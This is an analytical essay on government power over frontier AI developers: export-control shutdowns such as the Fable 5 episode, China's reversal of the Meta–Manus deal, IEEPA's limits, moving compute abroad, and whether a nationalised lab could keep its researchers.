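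Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It also promised to report serious ways around its safeguards quickly and to set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic presents these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, so they cannot all be attributed to the letter. Even so, the government gained a larger role in Anthropic's releases without buying a share or appointing a director, which is close to what Cheng and Katzke meant by soft nationalisation.

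Other developers noticed the shutdown. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it said the government had asked for this. A congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

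### One letter and every server

Lutnick could stop Fable 5 without knowing where Anthropic ran it. He wrote to the chief executive, and the company switched the model off everywhere, including on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies in other countries could not keep the service going because the same managers controlled all of them. Anthropic kept all its copies of the weights, so it could restore the service in a day when the government relented.

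The episode is therefore an example of stopping a model, and it provides little evidence about seizing one. The letter did not give the government a copy to use, although Lutnick could use the ban to bargain for earlier access to future models.

An order of this kind could hurt Larkfield's foreign branches more than its head office. The Oregon site could lawfully keep serving Americans if it had a way to check passports. Larkfield Ireland would have almost nobody left to serve, because nearly all its local customers are foreigners under American law. Most of its engineers are too, so they would need permission from Washington to open the complete model held there.

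Larkfield Ireland might ignore the letter. The Fable 5 case does not show what would happen next, because Anthropic complied and no subsidiary is known to have resisted. If the parent company wanted to obey, it could replace the Irish directors, as Rumasa's new managers could in England. If the parent secretly encouraged the defiance, its executives in California could face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaching the export laws.

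A dispute from 1982 suggests what a host government could do. President Ronald Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, whose parent company was in Texas, to deliver its compressors anyway, and it did. In response, the US government cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. A Dutch court also ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to fulfil a contract despite the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, after a serious quarrel with his European allies.

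Dresser France could defy Washington because the French government told it to, much as China's support let Nexperia's plants defy their head office. The penalty would be worse for Larkfield Ireland, because an AI company cut off from American technology would soon need new chips and a better model, whereas a compressor works for decades after delivery.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic and its customers suffered most of the losses. The government mainly lost trust and influence, which are harder to measure.

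Nobody has published a reliable figure for the revenue Anthropic lost, though the company warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

By a rough estimate, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, when almost the entire shutdown took place. Financial Express reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

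Revenue might have grown even faster without the shutdown. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, so the immediate loss was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had returned, which thezvi attributes mainly to stronger competition, some unpopular models and customers' dislike of Anthropic's rules on keeping their data.

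The shutdown might also have delayed Anthropic's share sale. The forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimated probability that the company would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic still published its prospectus in October 2026. The forecast was a reasonable guess about how nervous investors would be, but it did not measure actual harm.

The American organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies' cyber capabilities also suffered. There is no public count of flaws left unrepaired or attacks that succeeded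 because of the interruption.

Foreign rivals saw an opportunity to promote their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, under a licence that lets any business download and run it, and advertised its "borderless access". A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

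Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. Sakana's slogan was clearly a response, but the other two cases are less certain. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so Lutnick's letter could have influenced only the release date and the sales pitch. They give no evidence that Z.ai changed either.

Their best numbers come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. These measurements describe one platform and a trend that began long before June. To show that the shutdown drove customers away, they would need figures for the weeks just before and after it. Their claim that users around the world lost trust in American AI is plausible, but they cite no survey or count of cancelled contracts.

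But foreign governments had good reason to be alarmed. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. It concludes that most countries still could not build a leading model of their own. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of training the best models has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

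The article recommends cheaper protection, including open-weight models as a backup, local control over the computers that run a model, and negotiated guarantees of access. If Ireland negotiated guaranteed access to Larkfield's model, with a copy on servers under Irish control, a letter from Washington might no longer be enough to switch the model off, and Larkfield's executives might not be able to do so either.

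## Moving a developer abroad: Manus and the obstacles to leaving the United States

Days after the Fable 5 shutdown, the libertarian columnist Thomas Knapp urged American AI developers to leave the country. Manus, a Chinese company, had already tried to leave China. It moved to Singapore in 2025, and that December it agreed to sell itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. China cancelled the sale four months later, even though Manus was formally a Singaporean company. A frontier developer would have far more to move than Manus did, and the US government has powers over chips and money that could stop the developer from leaving.

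### Manus leaves China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out with little supervision. The agent relies mainly on other companies' models, so Manus had no large clusters of chips to move abroad.

Engineers at a company in Beijing developed the early version of Manus, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A second company, which later operated Manus, appeared in Singapore around 2023. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm, led a $75 million funding round in the spring of 2025. Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately after the US Treasury raised questions about the investment, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* reports that the company cut its team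 in China from 120 people to 40. By December, Manus said it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December. Neither company published the price, but most reports put it between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services in China, according to Fortune (2025).

Semafor writes that Beijing had reportedly approved Manus's move to Singapore. BISI says that neither company notified the Chinese authorities when they finalised the sale. If both accounts are right, China was willing to let Manus move abroad but objected when an American company was about to control it.

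### A meeting in Beijing

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the sale. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people. The authorities had not charged either man. It is unclear whether China has since lifted the ban.

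On 27 April the commission announced that it had prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the whole announcement in one sentence, which gives no reasons. Chinese law does not allow an appeal against such a decision.

The Chambers analysis reconstructs how a Chinese agency could claim authority over the sale of a Singaporean company. China's investment law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, and its security rules cover deals that give a foreigner actual control of a business in a key technology. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which let officials treat the early research in Beijing, the staff's move and the sale to Meta as a single series of events that began in China. Zhou (2026), in *The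 Meta-Manus deal*, similarly concludes that Chinese regulators look at where a business got its technology and people, and may disregard where its holding company is registered. The order gave no reasons, so both accounts are informed guesses, although Zhou practises law in Beijing and knows these regulators well.

Chinese officials cannot enforce an order in Singapore or California, so a legal theory alone would not have been enough. But they had power over two of the founders, Xiao and Ji, who were in Beijing, and over companies connected to Manus that were still registered in China. They could also put pressure on Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful but prepared to cancel it. If Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore, China would have had less power over them, but it could still have threatened Meta's revenue.

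### Manus after Meta

Cancelling the sale took months. In August Manus, citing regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions, told some users to back up their data so they could restore it after the separation, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in October from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

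China did not nationalise Manus. The founders kept their jobs, the product survived, and Meta appears to have got roughly its money back. But the company's owners lost the right to choose their buyer, and the investors who replaced Meta were mostly Chinese. A government may only need to control who buys a company to keep it out of foreign ownership.

Singapore made no public attempt to defend the sale. In July the minister Chee Hong Tat said that China had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). A month later, without mentioning Manus, the trade minister, Gan, told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that another state would breach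 Singapore's sovereignty if it enforced its laws there without consent. On this view China had done nothing wrong, because it had put pressure on people and companies outside Singapore.

Other Chinese developers took notice, and Moonshot and StepFun were among those considering whether to give up their overseas holding companies, according to a report relayed by Semafor. A founder with no plans to sell to an American buyer might reasonably conclude that a foreign parent company would bring suspicion and little protection.

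### The call to leave the United States

In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, Knapp argues that Lutnick's letter violated the First Amendment, because AI models are code and an American court has held that computer code is speech. He does not trust the courts or Congress to respect this, so he wants developers to move their headquarters and operations abroad. He suggests they look for a government that will promise not to interfere in return for investment and taxes at a reasonable rate.

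The legal precedent is weaker than he suggests. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The panel had also stressed that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, which people don't do with a model's trillion weights.

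Knapp also doesn't say which country would make the promise, where the chips would come from, or what a developer could do if the host later broke it. He suggests that data centres in space might eventually be outside the control of nearly all governments. But under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers and launches, so some country would still have jurisdiction over Larkfield's satellite.

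A company could start by moving only its legal home abroad. Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, came under a new Irish parent company in 2015, mainly for tax reasons, while its senior managers stayed in Minnesota. If Larkfield did the same, the US government could no longer gain control of the Irish and Japanese branches by taking the shares of a Delaware parent. It could still take the American subsidiary, including the Oregon data centre and any weights and contracts the subsidiary owned, and the executives would still be in California.

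Selling Larkfield to a foreign buyer would be harder. Zhou compares China's review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers of American businesses for security risks. In 2018 President Trump used this process to stop Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. A reorganisation like Medtronic's might fall outside the committee's powers if American shareholders still owned most of the company, but the president could intervene in other ways.

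### What a departing company would have to take

Anders Woodruff describes those other ways in his 2026 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He says a company that wanted to remove all the US government's leverage over it would have to stop using American cloud companies and move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country. Woodruff argues that the president could block most of this without new powers from Congress.

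The chips are the easiest things for the government to stop from leaving. American export rules cover advanced accelerators, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. Larkfield can usually send such chips to Ireland or Japan without a licence, but it would need one for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The government could quickly change these rules. It could also stop the company from buying replacements, since nearly every leading chip depends on American designs, software or equipment. In 2020 the United States used this dependence to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made its best chips. TSMC complied because it needed American equipment.

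Smuggling chips would not work on the necessary scale. Woodruff notes that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. At 3,000 chips per shipment, even one million would require more than 330 shipments. The chips would all come from well-known data centres, where the developer would have to explain the empty racks. Hundreds or thousands of employees also could not move abroad without a journalist finding out.

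A company that left its chips behind would still need a bank, and the president can use IEEPA to freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest. International banks tend to obey such orders, so Larkfield might struggle to pay its Irish staff even if it had money in Dublin.

Woodruff also expects the government to use these powers. He compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the maker of America's main fighter jets, announcing that it was moving to Canada. Officials would fear that the country would lose its lead in AI and that other companies might follow. He points out that stopping a developer from leaving is easier than nationalising it, because the president can block exports and transactions without a new law. Developers therefore can't bargain very convincingly by threatening to leave.

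### Replies to Woodruff

Readers of the essay pointed out that the US government was already letting American companies sell advanced chips to China and build data centres in the Middle East. An administration determined to keep AI at home would presumably allow neither. Woodruff accepted this as fair but weak evidence. He replied that American chipmakers keep the profits from exports, and that the government can stop future sales but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that a government can permit chip sales abroad and still punish a developer that defies it.

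Export rules probably did not cover the remote use of American servers when the Fable 5 dispute began, so a company might have moved its headquarters to Europe and kept renting computers in the United States. Woodruff argues that the company would not have escaped, because the owners of those computers would still have to obey American law. Leicht makes the same point about a European Anthropic in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. He thinks the administration could quickly restrict its access to Amazon's American data centres.

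Woodruff's claim that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal seems overstated. Larkfield could probably still send its Irish subsidiary a copy of the weights without a licence. The government would have to forbid the transfer in advance, or demand the copy back from a company it still controlled.

### How far IEEPA reaches

IEEPA has limits that could give a departing developer some protection. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An American company unhappy with its own government does not obviously pose such a threat. But the president could say that the threat came from foreign powers that might obtain the model, and courts very rarely question his judgement on whether an emergency exists.

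The law then covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". If Larkfield moves $1 billion between two Californian banks to pay American staff, the president cannot normally use IEEPA to stop it, because no foreigner is involved. He can stop it from sending the money to an Irish landlord, and probably also to its own Irish subsidiary, which is a foreign company under the law. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, because it believed that the Palestinian group Hamas had an interest in them. A federal appeals court upheld the freeze in 2003 and read "any interest" very broadly.

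So the requirement protects a company that stays at home much better than one that leaves, since a company can hardly move abroad without dealing with foreigners. Frontier developers have foreign shareholders, so the president could argue that even a company that stays holds property in which foreigners have an interest, but a court might well reject that. He can ordinarily freeze a departing company's money, but IEEPA allows him to confiscate property only in narrow circumstances, such as an armed attack on the United States, and only from foreigners involved in it.

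Congress also exempted "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, from IEEPA in 1988, and later made clear that the format does not matter. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked President Trump's attempt to use the law to ban the video app TikTok, partly because the exemption covered the films, photographs and news that people shared on it.

Larkfield could claim that its weights are informational too, because they are an already finished file of numbers that a customer can use to obtain text and pictures. The government would reply that a model is more like a machine than a book. Treasury rules limit the exemption to works that already exist, which might exclude future versions and work done for particular customers. Congress also excluded some exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons. Even a complete victory would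 limit only IEEPA, and Lutnick used a different law to restrict Fable 5.

The 2026 tariff case does not help developers much either. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not let the president tax them. Woodruff says his argument still holds because a tariff is a tax and a ban on transactions is not. He seems to be right, since IEEPA expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions. The ruling would matter more if a president tried something less familiar, such as charging developers a fee for every chip they installed abroad.

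### Staff who leave with nothing

The law restricts people from leaving much less than it restricts the export of chips. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel expenses, and California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government can revoke a passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents. But revoking the passports of hundreds of engineers who had merely changed jobs would be a big step.

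Employees who leave risk prosecution for what they take with them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. The US government can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it required them to have a licence to help make advanced chips in China, and some quickly stopped working for Chinese chipmakers. A similar rule for an AI company that left the United States would put its American staff in a difficult position wherever they lived.

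Woodruff accepts that employees can probably leave, but doubts that what they remember is enough to compete with the company they left. Mistral's record partly supports him, since its founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind and it makes good models but has not reached the frontier. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in about 2020 without taking its models, and they caught up within a few years. Skilled people can evidently rebuild a frontier developer if they get enough money and chips, both of which Anthropic found in the United States. One reply to Woodruff, citing the deal tracker Crunchbase, put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

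New investors would own whatever the staff built abroad. The old company's shareholders would be left with the offices, the contracts and a model with fewer people to improve it. That would be a poor result for anyone who hoped to save the company itself.

### Spreading out gradually

A developer might avoid a confrontation by leaving its existing chips where they are and installing many of its new ones abroad. Suppose Larkfield starts with 100 units of computing power, all in Oregon, and triples its total every year. If it installs half of each year's new chips in Ireland and Japan, it will have 100 of its 300 units abroad after one year and 400 of 900 (44%) after two, without moving any chips out of Oregon. One reader, replying to Woodruff, similarly argued that over two years or more, where companies install new hardware matters far more than where today's hardware is.

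A week after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, Leicht recommended something close to this. He thinks a sudden move to Europe is impossible. Amazon alone was bringing roughly a million of its Trainium2 chips online for Anthropic at a campus designed for 2.2 gigawatts, while all of Europe's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000 accelerators. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a Trainium2 is less powerful than the best Nvidia chips and the European figure leaves out private data centres. The planned European sites were also late. The EU's proposed "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028, and a privately planned one-gigawatt supercomputer in France had not got beyond a preliminary agreement.

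He therefore proposes that Canada, Britain and European countries gradually attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. They could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, faster permits for power stations, and looser copyright and data protection rules for training. He would present this to Washington as good for American companies, and let the US government limit what technology could leave. He thinks Washington would swiftly punish any plan that looked like poaching, and might also punish a public invitation that the company had not asked for.

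Leicht also thought Anthropic would be reluctant to disrupt its plans to sell shares. That sale has now taken place, so the timing no longer matters. But a listed company has to tell its shareholders about a large move, which makes it harder to move quietly.

Woodruff is less hopeful about a gradual move. He expects it to provoke a serious political reaction too, and says it would be difficult to become independent of American banks and cloud companies. His best evidence is the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, whose treatment of model weights came up in the Fable 5 dispute. The rule also limited where large data centre companies could put their chips. An American company that wanted a general authorisation to build around the world had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and 18 close allies combined.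 It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

If Larkfield had owned its data centres and divided its chips equally among Oregon, Ireland and Japan, it would have failed the first test because only a third of its chips would have been in the United States. The gradual plan above, with 44% abroad after two years, would have passed. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. If a later government revived it, a developer that had already exceeded the limit might have to move capacity home or stop expanding abroad.

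### Data centres in the Gulf and Europe

Most AI computing power is still in the United States, and some estimates put the US share well above the 54% that Richardson and colleagues cite. The research institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%, but its data covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Woodruff could not find good numbers on where each frontier developer's computing power is located, so nobody outside these companies can say how much of it a foreign government could reach.

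Developers have announced several large projects abroad. The table shows three of them as the companies described them in 2025. Plans like these often shrink, change customers or fall through.

| Project | Builder or owner | American developer | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI, operating it with Oracle | 1 gigawatt |
| Humain data centre, Saudi Arabia | Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | xAI | 500 megawatts |
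| Stargate Norway, near Narvik | Aker of Norway and Nscale of Britain | OpenAI, as a customer | 230 megawatts |

The developer would not own the building outright in any of these projects. The two in the Gulf depend on companies close to the ruling families. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president. An American developer that moved its model to the UAE to avoid US government control would therefore be putting it in a building run by a senior Emirati official.

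The US government also keeps control over the chips, so an operator that helped a developer flee the United States would risk losing its next shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allowance is about nine times the number of chips Mistral used to train Large 4, but only a fraction of the hundreds of thousands used in a frontier training run. The Emirates had also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

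European governments rely more on the EU's AI Act and on general laws, including those on data protection and copyright, which apply regardless of who owns the building. Leicht thinks developers would train at least some of their best models in Europe only if governments relaxed the rules on training data. Otherwise, a developer might keep training in America and use its European sites mainly to serve customers. The European branch would then have plenty of chips but little experience of building a new model.

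War is an additional problem in the Gulf. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities there on a single day in March 2026, so a developer could not have counted on those sites as independent backups. Cheap electricity and willing investors attract companies to the region, but its data centres may all come under attack in the same conflict.

### Protector or new master

A host government might resist American pressure if it had something to lose, as China did when the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia. But hosting would also give that government power over the developer, which should worry the developer. If part of the company is in France, Leicht argues, the French government can make it honour a contract to supply its latest model by threatening to switch off the data centre. He also argues that a group of countries with 10% of the world's computing power for running models could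 raise prices everywhere by taking that capacity offline. He compares such countries to oil exporters, whose small shares of world supply have often given them considerable influence.

He admits that developers might hesitate to accept this. He replies that any government, including the American one, can switch off the data centres on its territory, so developers are better off having them in several countries. This is reasonable advice for a company that mainly wants to keep serving customers, but it doesn't reduce the number of governments that can put pressure on the company, and each will want something for its cooperation.

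A developer could ask the host country for written guarantees before it moved. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. But Luxembourg made that promise to another state. The equivalent for an American developer would be a promise to the United States, which would protect the servers from the host government but not from the US government. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centres on its territory operate under foreign law, but this too would rely on agreements with foreign governments.

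A promise made directly to the company would be easier to break. Many countries have signed investment treaties that let foreign companies claim compensation before an international tribunal if the government takes their property. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and in 2019 a tribunal ordered it to pay the American company about $8.7 billion, which ConocoPhillips was still trying to collect years later. An AI model, unlike oil, would no longer be valuable after twelve years.

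Some host countries might protect a company by doing nothing. Singapore's home affairs minister, Shanmugam, said in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* that his country investigates breaches only of its own laws and does not enforce other countries' export controls, though companies operating there should take those controls into account. If Washington objected to a copy of Larkfield's model in Singapore, the police might leave the servers alone. The banks and chip suppliers that Larkfield needed would still have to choose between Larkfield and the United States, and Singapore's government would probably not try to change their minds.

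A developer's size also affects its relationship with its host country. Singapore could stay out of the Manus dispute because little in its economy depended on a company with 105 employees. If a frontier developer moved most of its business to a smaller country, it might become that country's largest taxpayer and user of electricity, and the country's army and hospitals might soon rely on the company's models. The government would then have a strong reason to defend the company against Washington, and an equally strong reason to stop it from moving again.

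## What a government would hold after a takeover

Taking all of Larkfield's shares would give the US government the current model, but the government would soon need a better one. The people who know how to build it could resign, and investors could refuse to fund it. Neither problem depends much on where Larkfield keeps its servers.

### A former insider's scenario

J. Hallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a takeover could fail in this way. Hallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer and wrote the essay after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He calls the scenario a thought experiment with invented details, and sets the legal questions aside by assuming that a determined government will find or write a suitable law.

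In the scenario, the government gradually takes control of Anthropic:

1. The Pentagon uses a priority order to get an existing model on its own terms. Within three months, the best commercial models have overtaken it.
2. The Pentagon gets the newest model, without the disputed contract terms. The model still refuses some military requests, because Anthropic trained it to.
3. The Pentagon demands a version that does not refuse. Anthropic loses in court and produces one, but the work takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped staying late and started covering themselves with paperwork.
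4. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. Their colleagues take over systems they do not know well, which slows down other projects.
5. Investors worry that the government might take the company's technology, so its value falls. It struggles to raise money but still owes billions for computing power.
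6. The government guarantees the company's loans and computing contracts to prevent a wider crash. In return it gets board seats and more classified work, and security clearances divide the staff.
7. The employees' shares lose their value, more people leave and customers switch to rivals. The government now controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The second step has partly happened, since the evidence against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included Claude's refusals at one agency. But the government has not forced Anthropic to retrain a model, so nobody knows how the company's staff would react.

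Hallard expects a slowdown because developers have no reliable way to build a better model. He says experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands, and that a handful of researchers can determine whether a developer leads the field or falls into the middle of it. The government can seize code and weights, but much of what these researchers know exists only in their heads.

Even a small delay would matter. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each release a new model every four months. If government pressure stretches Larkfield's cycle to five months, after 20 months the rival will have released five models and Larkfield four. The gap could grow faster than this, because developers use their own models to write software, including the software for building the next model.

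The financial part of the scenario looks weaker now than when Hallard wrote it. He assumed a company that was far from profitable and depended on new investment. Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and has since sold shares to the public. Its main cloud commitments average roughly $27 billion to $38 billion a year, and it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so it could probably keep paying for a while even if it stopped growing. The New York Times counted a wider set of commitments, averaging up to $81 billion a year, which would be much harder to pay.

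A blacklisting that leaves the managers in place is also much milder than what Hallard imagines. Investors might react very differently if the government forced Anthropic to retrain its model or replaced its chief executive.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

Legal control of an AI developer can be worth little without its employees, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. On 17 November, the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned less than a week after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

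The directors controlled the company and its weights throughout. They probably gave in because they would soon have had almost nobody to build the next model.

Employees would find it harder to resist a government than OpenAI's small board. OpenAI's staff never had to carry out their threat to leave, and many had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft also had chips ready and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed their work quickly. If Washington took over Larkfield, it could warn other companies not to hire the whole team, and those with large government contracts would probably comply.

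The threat by OpenAI's staff to quit did not depend on the company having data centres abroad. A developer with every server in Oregon would have the same protection against an owner its employees refused to work for. The threat of resignations would not deter a government that wanted the model off the market.

### Replacing the people who leave

Researchers change employers often. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks job moves, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. It also found that about a third of OpenAI's hires left within two years, compared with a fifth of Anthropic's. None of these people left to escape a government, so the figures show how easily they can move but not how many would leave after a takeover.

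The American developer Inflection shows what can remain when most of a team leaves. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its roughly 70 employees and paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Inflection kept its models and its legal existence, but by the end of that year it had given up trying to build frontier models. Its owners at least received a large payment, which a government would not get if the staff of a developer it had taken over simply resigned.

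Three or four resignations might do less damage than Hallard expects, as long as other good researchers still want to join. OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic, and in 2024 it lost several more of its leaders, including its chief scientist and chief technology officer, but it stayed at the frontier.

The government would find it harder than a private company would to attract researchers. Most civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while Meta offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions. Washington could avoid this pay limit by paying a contractor to run Larkfield, as it does at Los Alamos. But Hallard says that a surprising number of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the purpose of the work. He adds that Meta had still not caught up with the leading American developers by early 2026. Good researchers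 do not automatically make a good team, which is a problem both for a government hiring replacements and for a rival that hires a few of Larkfield's people.

The government would have more power over foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who resigns generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the government could make it easier to find one at companies it favoured. Some engineers would stay at Larkfield for that reason. Others would leave the United States, and might well apply to Larkfield Ireland.

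### Research that needs fewer people

Hallard gives the best argument against his own scenario. Developers are trying to automate their research, and as they succeed, they depend less on people who can quit. He writes that a company relying on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government could therefore wait until research is automated before taking over a developer.

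Suppose each essential person has a 5% chance of leaving after a takeover, whatever the others do. A government that needs 200 such people should expect to lose ten, while one that needs 15 has a 46% chance of losing nobody. Offering each person $50 million to stay would cost $10 billion for 200 people and $750 million for 15. The smaller group might still leave together, because colleagues influence each other, as they did at OpenAI, but the government could negotiate with 15 people individually.

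The companies say this change has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

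All these figures come from companies with an interest in impressing investors. In an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A government may most need the remaining staff to judge which results to believe.

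Automation would also help a foreign branch. If Larkfield's model could do most of the research, a few engineers in Dublin might be able to develop it further without their colleagues in California. They would still need many more chips than the Irish site has.

### Half the shares

A government can avoid some of these problems by taking shares and leaving the managers, staff and servers where they are. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this in June 2026 in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI. If Larkfield had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half the company.

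The bill covers chipmakers and data centre owners as well as developers. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could spend 5% of the fund each year, about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every American. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders plans to pay people that amount. Unless the fund sold shares, the money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends, and a developer that spends its revenue on data centres has little to pay out.

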